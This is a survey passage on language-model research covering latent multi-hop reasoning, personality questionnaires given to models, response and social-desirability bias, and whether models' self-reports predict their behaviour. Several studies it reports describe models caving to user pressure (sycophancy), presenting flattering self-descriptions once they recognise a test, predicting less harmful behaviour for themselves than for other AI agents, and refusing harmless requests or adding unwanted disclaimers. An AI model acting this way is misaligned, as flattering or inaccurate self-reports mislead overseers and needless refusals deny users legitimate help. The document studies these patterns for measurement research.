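Without looking inside a model, it's hard to tell whether it has combined two facts. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer "the United States" just because her name often appears near those words. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions where the person and the answer might have appeared together in training. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that removing such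 shortcuts cut performance to nearly a third.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions that leave little room for shortcuts, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Always guessing the most common answer would score under 5%. The models had to answer immediately, though the best results for Opus 4 and Gemini came from prompts that added the numbers 1 to 300 after the question.

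| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four steps. Gemini's reasoning mode can't be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

Small models do far worse, even when they can recall both facts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), Karmim, Martí and colleagues invented 100,000 people and trained small models on their biographies. The models answered questions about single facts with up to 97% accuracy, but scored close to zero when asked for the birthday of someone's friend. The researchers then added texts that combined such facts for some of the people. Accuracy rose to as much as 76% for people who were in that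 group but not in the final question training. It stayed at 1–2% for everyone outside the group. The models seem to have learned something about particular people, rather than a general way to combine facts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a possible reason why models fail to combine two facts they know. They studied a small eight-layer model. It could combine a new first fact with a second fact if it had practised using the second fact as a second step, but not if it had learned that fact only on its own. When it failed, the early layers still produced the right intermediate concept, but the later layers hadn't learned to use it with the second fact. Someone who checked only for the intermediate concept would have thought the model was reasoning correctly even when it failed.

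This would also fit a result in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), in which Balesni and colleagues taught invented facts to larger models, including GPT-4o. The models couldn't combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, perhaps because they had practised using the real fact in many contexts during pretraining.

### From small models to frontier ones

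Missing knowledge can't explain every failure. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later study in the same series as Ye and colleagues' work, put all the facts in the prompt. It gave three people's birth years, said who else was born in the same year as each, and asked when one of those others was born. The best models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got about 50% right, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

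The failure of models this size is weak evidence about much larger ones. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right without a written trace. There are 81 million ways to multiply one four-digit number by another, so the model is very unlikely to have memorised them all. But its parameters are private, and the score doesn't show what method it used.

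Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They put rows of dots or other filler between the question and the answer. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. Neither model was specially trained to use filler. The models Wei and colleagues tested in 2022 may have needed such training.

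When a question required adding two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the researchers could read the first number from activity at the early dots and the second from activity at later ones. The sum appeared just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the numbers without adding them.

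To test whether the model used this activity, Brauer and colleagues replaced it with activity from the dots in a similar question. In one test, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's most likely outputs, but the model gave that answer only 13% of the time. The activity at the dots therefore affected the answer but did not fully determine it, as expected with the original question still in the prompt.

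These experiments only partly close the gap between small models and frontier ones, because none was run on the models that produced the mathematical proofs of late 2026. The tasks were also much simpler than a long proof, which takes many steps spread across a written trace, while finding a capital takes two internal steps. To study a proof in the same way, researchers would have to alter an intermediate result inside the network and follow the change through the trace to the finished proof.

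## Giving a model a personality questionnaire

Most evidence that a model has a personality comes from researchers giving it a questionnaire written for people and adding up the answers. They make choices at each step, and some of these choices can change the result more than switching models would.

### From statements to a score

The researcher first chooses an inventory, a standard questionnaire with a published scoring key. For the Big Five, common choices are the IPIP-NEO, with 300 statements, and the Big Five Inventory (BFI), with 44. The prompt usually contains an instruction, a statement such as "I am the life of the party" and a list of permitted answers, often from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". The researcher can put all the statements in one conversation or start a new one for each.

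To get an answer, researchers can use a program to search the model's reply for a number, or use software that restricts the model to the permitted answers. If they can see the network's probabilities, they can also take whichever answer from "1" to "5" has the highest probability. They also have to decide how to treat a reply with no valid answer. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, counted it as a 3, the middle of the scale. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, threw out the whole questionnaire.

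Many inventories include reverse-keyed items, for which agreement lowers the trait score. On an extraversion scale, "I am introverted" is reverse-keyed. If answers run from 1 to 5, the researcher subtracts the answer to a reverse-keyed item from 6, so a 2 becomes a 4, and then averages all the items for that trait.

The usual measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which shows how well the items agree. Its formula is the one given earlier for averages over many occasions, $kr/(1 + (k-1)r)$, where $k$ is now the number of items and $r$ is the average correlation between pairs of items. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of about 0.81, and researchers usually accept anything above 0.7. But answers can correlate only if they vary, so the researcher needs either many models or one model under many different prompts. These two kinds of variation measure different things,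 and much of the disagreement about models' personalities comes from confusing them.

### Choices that change the score

Asking a model the same question again reveals little, because the answer usually stays the same. Sühr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at three temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks tokens), and most answers never changed. Under neutral conditions, *PTCBENCH* (2026) likewise found very similar scores over five repeats, and low to moderate neuroticism in every model it tested.

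Scores are less steady when the order or wording of the questionnaire changes. Tosato and colleagues gave open models the same statements in 250 different orders and 100 different wordings. Even for models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to a single question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 once has a standard deviation of 0.3, so this is modest variation for one answer. If nine such answers varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.1. But answers in a shared conversation can influence one another, and changing the order alone sometimes shifted trait scores a lot.

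Asking each question in a fresh conversation removes the effect of question order, but it doesn't always make answers more consistent. Including the earlier questions and answers made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters less consistent and larger ones more consistent, although there were only four larger models. Letting models reason before answering also usually made their answers vary more. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification each time, and the different justifications lead to different answers.

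An instruction to play a character can change the scores much more. When Tosato and colleagues told models to answer as a teacher, the models scored higher on traits that people generally admire, and they scored lower when the instruction described someone with an antisocial personality. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which answers also changed after researchers reversed the order of the answer options or negated the statements. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a test that combined such changes with different languages and instructions in 2,500 configurations. A personality score from a single configuration is therefore weak evidence of a trait.

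### The case for reliable and valid scores

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, made the best-known case that these scores can be meaningful. They tested 18 models, in a study that they later expanded and published in Nature Machine Intelligence as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025). To get varied answers from each model, they told it to respond as one of 50 people described in a few sentences, such as someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. They combined these descriptions with five ways of introducing the statements and five ways of presenting the options:

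$$50 \times 5 \times 5 = 1{,}250 \text{ profiles}$$

Each model answered 419 items for every profile, in the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 11 related questionnaires. The researchers then checked whether each trait's items agreed with one another, and whether the IPIP-NEO and the BFI gave similar results. Post-training to follow instructions made a large difference. These are the average correlations between a trait's scores on the two inventories:

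| Model | Before training to follow instructions | After |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 62 billion parameters | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o and the largest tuned version of PaLM both reached 0.90. The reliability measures for the tuned 62-billion-parameter PaLM were in the mid to high 0.90s, whereas the untuned version's alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67.

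Two unrelated traits could also correlate if a model gave every flattering answer. The researchers therefore required a trait's score on one inventory to correlate more strongly with the same trait on the other than with different traits, by an average of at least 0.40. GPT-4o passed with 0.48, and GPT-3.5 Turbo failed with 0.28. They also compared the scores with the 11 other questionnaires. Agreeable people tend to be less aggressive, for example, and the larger tuned models' scores showed the same pattern. These comparisons were all between questionnaires, so they show that the models' self-descriptions are consistent, but not whether their behaviour matches.

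*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* counts eight of the 18 models as having high reliability and validity. The published abstract also limits the finding to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, a news item from Cambridge Judge Business School, where some of the researchers work, omits this limit and says that chatbots' personality "can be reliably tested and precisely shaped".

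*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) got similar results with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire with 567 true-or-false statements. Alpha was mostly around 0.8, about the same as in people. When the researchers strongly described a character as, say, depressed, large tuned models' scores moved in the expected direction 98–100% of the time. The inventory also has built-in checks for careless answering. One of them flagged Falcon-7B Instruct, which had answered yes to 96% of the statements, and the researchers excluded it.

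Both studies got their varied answers by assigning characters to the models. A high correlation therefore shows that a character who seems outgoing on one questionnaire also seems outgoing on another. This is good evidence that a model can play a part consistently, but it doesn't show that the model has a characteristic personality when nobody assigns it one. Serapio-García and colleagues call the personality "synthetic" and mostly write about a model's ability to emulate traits, which is a reasonable description of what they measured.

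### Separating a trait from a response bias

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 29 instruments to 56 models without assigned characters. Each instrument was a scale or task that measured one trait. Five were the Big Five scales of the IPIP-NEO, and the other 24 measured attitudes to risk. For comparison, they used existing answers from 20,993 people for the personality scales and 1,507 for the risk instruments.

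They assumed that respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ has three parts besides the midpoint of the scale:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint (3 on a five-point scale), and $\theta_i$ is the respondent's level of the trait. The key $k_j$ is +1 for a forward item, on which agreement counts towards the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias $b_i$ is a tendency to choose high or low numbers regardless of the statement's content, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise.

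A forward item can't separate the trait from the bias. If a model strongly agrees that it is talkative, it may be describing itself as an extravert or just choosing high numbers. A reverse-keyed item can separate them, because the trait should now push the answer down while the bias still pushes it up. Averaged over many items, the noise mostly disappears, which leaves

$$\bar{R}_f = \theta + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar{R}_r = 2m - \theta + b$$

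for the forward and reverse-keyed items respectively. Subtracting one average from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat b = \frac{\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r}{2} - m$$

Suppose a model, A, averages 4.4 on the forward items for extraversion and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. It agrees that it is talkative, and also tends to agree that it is quiet. The forward items alone give it a score of 4.4, which would make it very extraverted. The reverse-keyed items alone give it 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, which would make it rather introverted. The combined estimate of the trait is 3 + (4.4 − 3.8)/2 = 3.3, and the bias is (4.4 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.1. The table compares A with two other invented models:

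| Model | Forward average | Reverse-keyed average | Score from forward items | Score from reverse-keyed items | Trait estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| B | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | −1.1 |
| C | 4.4 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |

On a questionnaire with only forward items, A and C would look identical and B would look like their opposite. In fact A and B have the same trait estimate and differ only in bias. More generally, if a share $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the equation gives an expected score of

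$$\theta + (1 - 2p)\,b$$

A's score would be 4.4 with no reverse-keyed items, 3.85 if they made up a quarter of the questionnaire, and 3.3 if they made up half. Someone could therefore make A look more or less extraverted just by changing the share of reverse-keyed items.

### Differences between models and between people

If people differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on the forward items should have low averages on the reverse-keyed ones. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages should be high or low together. Meyer and colleagues used the correlation $\rho$ between the two averages to estimate the share of the differences that comes from bias:

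$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances of the trait and the bias across respondents. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounts for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across the Big Five, bias accounts for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of those between models.

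Five models gave the same number to every statement, but the models' correlations were all still positive after excluding them. Some reverse-keyed items contain a negation, which models can misread, but leaving those items out also made little difference.

These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that bias determines 81–90% of each answer. If all the models were almost equally agreeable, even a small bias could account for most of the differences between them. But the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint for every trait, as one would expect if their answers depended little on the statements' content.

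Bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. A model that prefers high numbers will agree with every forward-keyed item, so the items will correlate across models as if they measured something real. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, models had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the items hardly correlated, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one task. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation between items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. The pattern held in all ten combinations of conditions tested, including fresh and shared conversations and two ways of extracting the answers.

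Tasks that ask a model to choose between gambles have the same problem as those that ask it to rate statements. If the riskier gamble is always option B, a model that tends to answer B looks like a risk-taker. The riskier gamble needs to be option A about half the time, for the same reason that questionnaires need reverse-keyed items.

More capable models were less biased, but the bias didn't disappear. The ten proprietary models averaged a bias of 0.23 across the instruments that could be scored both ways, compared with 0.48 for the 46 open models and 0.09 for the average person. Among the open models, size made little difference. The cause of the bias is unclear. Training a model to please users might make it agree too readily, but some models leaned towards disagreement.

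Sühr and colleagues had found a related problem in 2023, when they compared three models with about a million people on a 50-item questionnaire. They measured "agree bias", the score from forward items minus the score from reverse-keyed ones. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while the average for people was close to zero. Agree bias is twice Meyer and colleagues' $b$, so $b$ would be 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two. GPT-4 had a higher agree bias than 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

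Sühr and colleagues also tested whether models' answers form the same five groups as people's. In people, answers to the extraversion items tend to rise and fall together, and separately from answers about conscientiousness, for example. They had the models answer the BFI-2, a newer version of the BFI, as 100 different characters, and none of the models reproduced the five groups cleanly. GPT-4's alpha was still 0.90 or more, which would normally suggest a reliable scale, but they argue that a high alpha means little when the items don't group as the scale assumes. The result also weakens the favourable case, because these were assigned characters too. Sühr and colleagues suggest that Serapio-García and colleagues may have found more consistent results because they used a longer questionnaire or tested different models.

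### Answers that make a good impression

People often describe themselves as kinder or calmer than they are, a habit that psychologists call social desirability bias. Models can answer in a similar way. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many items each prompt contained. These are GPT-4's scores:

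| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

The average change was 1.2 times the standard deviation among people, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to roughly the top 12%. Every trait moved in the direction people tend to admire.

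Salecha and colleagues think the models answered differently once they could tell they were taking a personality test. Given only five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey, with only one item in the prompt, had about the same effect as showing it five items at once. Rewording the items or randomizing their order made little difference.

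A tendency to agree can't fully explain this. When the researchers reversed every item, so that agreeing would push scores in the undesirable direction, the scores still moved in the desirable direction, but by 0.54 standard deviations instead of about 1.2. The newest of these models dates from early 2024, so the size of the effect may be quite different now.

Balancing forward- and reverse-keyed items doesn't remove this bias. A model that has learned to present itself as agreeable will agree that it is kind and disagree that it is rude. In Meyer and colleagues' equation, this pattern is indistinguishable from a real trait. The flattering answers could also be accurate, since developers train assistants to be helpful and polite. But GPT-4's agreeableness can't be both 3.64 and 4.41, and the questionnaire doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

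The two studies may also help explain each other's results. With one item per prompt, most of GPT-4's scores were fairly close to 3. Meyer and colleagues asked each question in a fresh conversation and also found trait estimates near the midpoint. Models may produce a more distinctive profile only when the prompt makes clear that they are describing a personality.

### Limits of the challenge

Meyer and colleagues tested each model in a single default state, with no assigned character and greedy decoding. Their results challenge the claim that differences in default scores show differences in personality, but they don't refute Serapio-García and colleagues' finding that some models can play characters consistently. A response bias alone would have lowered alpha in that study, because the IPIP-NEO has nearly equal numbers of forward and reverse-keyed items.

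Only ten of the 56 models were proprietary, which the researchers consider too few to draw separate statistical conclusions about. They tested those ten under only one combination of conditions. Their equation is deliberately simple, and it doesn't account for a model's tendency to choose the middle option or for some statements being easier to agree with than others.

Another limit is that the questionnaires were written for people, who have bodies and social lives. A model can't go to a party, so it's unclear what an honest answer to "I like to go to parties" would be. Meyer and colleagues accept that models might show stable profiles on questions that suit them better, and warn against concluding that models have no dispositions.

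Attempts to write such questions have had mixed results. Tosato and colleagues reworded items, for example replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers varied about as much as before. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) based its questionnaire on behaviour that differs between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The questionnaire had 300 items, including 240 ordinary statements, about half of them reverse-keyed. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times in fresh conversations.

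The statements formed five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The same groups appeared in both halves of the data, and every alpha was at least 0.93. This is better evidence of consistent self-description than a high alpha on a questionnaire with only forward items. But Contreras kept only the 100 statements that grouped well and scored each one in the direction that fitted its group in the data, so some response bias could remain.

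The other 60 items each described a situation and offered four possible responses. If the questionnaire measured lasting traits, a model whose answers to the ordinary statements indicated caution should also have tended to choose cautious responses here. But the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Answers to the ordinary statements also barely predicted how people rated the models' actual behaviour.

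## Checking whether a model's self-description predicts its behaviour

Checking whether a model's self-description predicts behaviour observed separately is a stronger test than comparing its answers across questionnaires. A person who claims to be punctual on every form may still be late every morning, and comparing the forms would never reveal it. Response bias and flattering answers can make two questionnaires agree, because they affect both, but they wouldn't obviously make a model take fewer risks in a game. By definition, a trait also has to help predict behaviour, so a consistent score that predicts nothing doesn't measure a trait.

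### Four behavioural tasks

Much of the evidence comes from four tasks that Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, adapted from experiments on people.

The risk task is a card game in which the model chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, while a bad card loses points and ends the game, so turning over more cards counts as taking more risk. One weakness is that the prompt tells the model to maximise its points. If 31 cards earn 10 points each and one loses 100, the average score is highest at 21 or 22 cards. A model that calculates this will choose the same number however cautious it is.

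The second task measures sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user thinks. The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's remark that the opposite answer is more ethical. The score is how often the model switches its answer. The dilemmas have no objectively correct answer, so switching isn't a factual mistake.

In the honesty test, the model answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It then sees its answer again and gives a second rating. Half the questions include invented names or things. A model is overconfident if its ratings are higher than its accuracy justifies, and inconsistent if its two ratings differ.

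The bias task is a text version of the Implicit Association Test. The model labels words such as "peace", "joy" and "violence" with one of two groups, for example "Black" or "White". Its bias score is highest if it gives all the pleasant words to one group and all the unpleasant ones to the other.

### Broad traits and assigned characters

Han and colleagues gave 12 models these tasks, along with questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation. The models ranged from one with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The questionnaires cover six traits and the tasks give five measures of behaviour, two of them for honesty, so there are 30 possible links between a trait and a behaviour. Research on people suggests a direction for most of these links. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks.

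About 24% of the links between the models' answers and their behaviour were statistically significant. That is more than chance would normally produce, so the two weren't completely unrelated. But 52% of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, and guessing would get 50%, so what psychologists know about people didn't help predict the direction. In people, for instance, conscientiousness goes with less overconfidence, but when these models described themselves as more conscientious, they tended to be more overconfident.

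The exception was Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose links ran in the human direction 82% of the time. This could be luck. Even if no model were really better than chance, the probability that at least one of 12 would appear to be is about

$$1 - 0.975^{12} \approx 26\%$$

GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%. Neither score is clearly above chance, so it's also possible that the links become more human-like in larger models.

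The researchers then assigned characters, with prompts such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." They measured how well they could tell from a score whether the model had received such a prompt. A coefficient of $\beta$ means that a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the model had received the prompt by $e^\beta$. For self-reported agreeableness, $\beta$ was 3.95, which multiplies the odds by about 52, while for sycophancy it was 0.03, which multiplies them by 1.03. Across three wordings of the prompt, the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, so one wording may have had a modest effect. A disciplined, goal-oriented character also changed the questionnaire answers but had no clear effect on behaviour in the card game.

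This is good evidence that a character can change what a model writes about itself much more than what it does in these tasks, but weaker evidence that the models have no traits. An agreeable person can be kind to someone and still disagree about a moral dilemma, so sycophancy may be a poor measure of agreeableness. The study also left out reasoning models.

### Asking about specific intentions

Broad traits predict single acts weakly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, while people's stated intentions correlate with their acts at about 0.47. Several of the same researchers therefore asked 11 models about each task directly in a second study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). Instead of rating a general statement such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious", a model rated a specific one such as "I intend to flip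 cards carefully". The questions came from the theory of planned behaviour, in which an intention depends on someone's attitude to an act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have.

Each task had two questionnaires about different, sometimes opposing, policies. For sycophancy, one was about relying on your own judgement and the other about deferring when unsure. Each model did each task about 54 times, under 27 combinations of settings for each policy. The correlations therefore show whether a model behaved differently when it described itself differently, and don't compare one model with another.

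When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between them was 0.40 on the three tasks where the researchers expected a positive link. The best Big Five traits correlated at only 0.06 to 0.07 with behaviour on those tasks. Unreliable answers don't explain these weak correlations, because when the models played assigned characters, the Big Five scales were about as reliable as they are in people.

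The researchers then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The first two columns of figures below show how well the models' stated attitudes (for honesty) or intentions (for the other tasks) predicted their behaviour. The last column shows how closely their behaviour matched between the two arrangements.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of behaviour |
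|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Word association | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The theory covers deliberate acts, while the word-association task is meant to detect automatic associations, so the task served as a check. The correlation was negative, meaning that the more strongly a model stated an intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its answers were. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire, but they didn't test that explanation.

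### How earlier answers can produce the agreement

If a model agrees in a questionnaire that it intends to rely on its own judgement, that answer is still in the conversation when a user disagrees with the model, and holding firm is the natural way to continue the text. The questions alone can have the same effect, because a question about a policy also describes the policy. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt whatever policy they had been asked about, without being told to. The questionnaire can therefore influence both the self-report and the behaviour, and make them match even if the model has no lasting disposition.

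The results for sycophancy fit this explanation well. The models almost never switched their answers after questions about independent judgement, but several switched 75–100% of the time when the test was in a separate conversation. The models' self-reports were fairly similar in both cases, with a correlation of 0.59, so most of the change was in the behaviour. A company that tested for sycophancy straight after such a questionnaire could conclude that its model resists pressure when it usually gives in.

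Honesty held up better, but Kocielnik and colleagues call that result provisional because the two policies in the honesty task aren't opposites. The task also relies on the model's confidence ratings, which are a kind of self-report. Across the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B clearly kept a positive correlation in separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen3-235B, the exception in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

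Assigning the models 30 different characters made their self-reports more stable between conversations, but it didn't restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it.

### Questions about models' own habits

Self-report may fail because psychologists wrote the questionnaires for people. Contreras tested this with the earlier questionnaire about models' habits. Each of the 25 models also answered 20 ordinary requests five times, which produced 2,500 replies. Three language models rated all the replies for the five habits the questionnaire measures, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

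On average, self-report correlated with the human ratings at 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The human raters and the judge models agreed much better, at 0.51, so the models did differ in ways that observers could detect. But the human ratings were noisy, and noise limits how high a correlation can be. If $R_s$ is the reliability of the self-reports and $R_h$ that of the human ratings, the highest correlation anyone should expect is

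$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{R_s R_h}$$

The models' self-reports were almost perfectly repeatable, and people's ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, so the correlation between the two could have been as high as about 0.78. The actual correlation was −0.14. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it far more guarded.

Verbosity was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 when the limit was only about 0.55. The confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70, so even this link is uncertain. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted the number of words in a model's replies (0.12). It may relate more to whether readers feel a reply contains things they didn't ask for.

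The choice of raters can change the conclusion. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, self-report correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. Someone who used only the judge models would have concluded that self-report predicted responsiveness fairly well. The difference is only just statistically significant, but it's a good reason to check judge models' ratings against people's.

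This study makes it hard to blame the failure entirely on questions about parties and moods. But it used only four requests per habit, and different requests might have revealed the habits more clearly.

### Tasks that track traits in people

A task can also fail because it doesn't measure the trait in anyone. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out by testing their tasks on people first. Up to 94 participants filled in a Big Five questionnaire and responded to short scenarios with a number from 0 to 99 and a reason. A language model turned each response into a trait score. The researchers revised or replaced scenarios over three rounds and kept 11 whose scores correlated significantly with the matching part of the questionnaire. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.54. Some are probably too high, because selecting tasks for their correlations also favours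 those that were high by chance.

They then measured the gap between self-report and behaviour in 14 models. If $K_i$ is the questionnaire score for trait $i$ and $D_i$ the score from the scenarios, both from 1 to 5, the gap is

$$G = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(K_i - D_i)^2$$

averaged over three runs. People had a gap of 0.445, and 11 of the 14 models had a larger one. GLM-5, a Chinese model, scored 1.08 for neuroticism on the questionnaire and 3.39 in the scenarios. That trait alone accounts for about 1.07 of its total gap of 1.79.

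Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, had the smallest gap, 0.189. Yang and colleagues point out that its scores were mostly close to 3 on both measures, so they matched even though the model showed little personality. The gap can also be large when self-report is informative. If every model overstated its agreeableness by exactly one point, their questionnaire scores would still put them in the right order.

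When the researchers assigned models a high or low level of a trait, 12 of the 14 followed the instruction more closely on the questionnaire than in the scenarios. The average gap shrank by 21% across 13 models when they first had to state their personality, say which traits the situation involved and plan a consistent response. These steps may help a developer keep a chatbot in character, but a tester who tells a model to be consistent can't then treat the consistency as evidence of a trait.

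### Knowledge of itself or of assistants in general

Even an accurate prediction may not come from self-knowledge. A model has read a great deal about AI assistants, so it might predict its own behaviour by describing a typical one. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, controlled for this by asking the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They compared 12 models' predictions with their behaviour on nine tests. In the test of sycophancy, for example, a model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each of many school and university subjects. These are the average correlations between predicted and actual behaviour:

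| What the model saw | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself gave no advantage in predicting its behaviour, and other models' predictions about themselves did better, at 0.35. It mainly made the answer more flattering. Given only a description, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge, though the comparison couldn't rule out a small one.

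Models may still have stable dispositions. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) first recorded how 18 models carried out 86 everyday tasks, without using self-reports. They tracked 23 habits, such as when a model asks questions or searches the web. For instance, when asked how to limit a child's tablet use, Claude asked which device it was, while GPT gave instructions for several. The researchers built one profile of each model from half of the tasks and another from the other half. When they matched each profile from the first half to the closest one from the second, the two belonged to the same model 90% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

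The same models were poor at describing these habits. Song and colleagues asked 14 of them to choose their usual behaviour from a list of options, and the choice matched their most common behaviour for 50.9% of the habits. Random choices would have matched 33.3%. The study relied on a simulated user and a judge model, and the judge model agreed with the majority of human raters in about 84% of the cases they checked. The habits are also narrower than traits like agreeableness. But they are good evidence that models have dispositions, meaning recurring patterns of behaviour, and they show that a model can have such patterns even if it fails a questionnaire.

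### How to test a claimed trait

To test the claim that a model stands its ground when users disagree with it, the tester should first define the behaviour precisely enough to count it. One measure is the share of correct answers the model keeps after a user objects without giving a reason. The user gives no reason because changing an answer in response to a good argument isn't weakness. Before running the test, the tester should also decide what share would support the claim and what share would refute it.

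The next step is to choose many situations, such as objections about medicine, history and cooking from both polite and angry users. With $m$ situations and $n$ replies in each, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}}$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between situations and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between replies to the same one. Suppose the model keeps its answer half the time on average, but the rate varies between situations with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The table shows what 100 replies can achieve:

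| Situations | Replies in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10.0 points |
| 20 | 5 | 6.4 points |
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 points |

New situations test a model's self-description better than repeats of the same situation. A few repeats are still useful for measuring how much its behaviour varies when nothing else changes.

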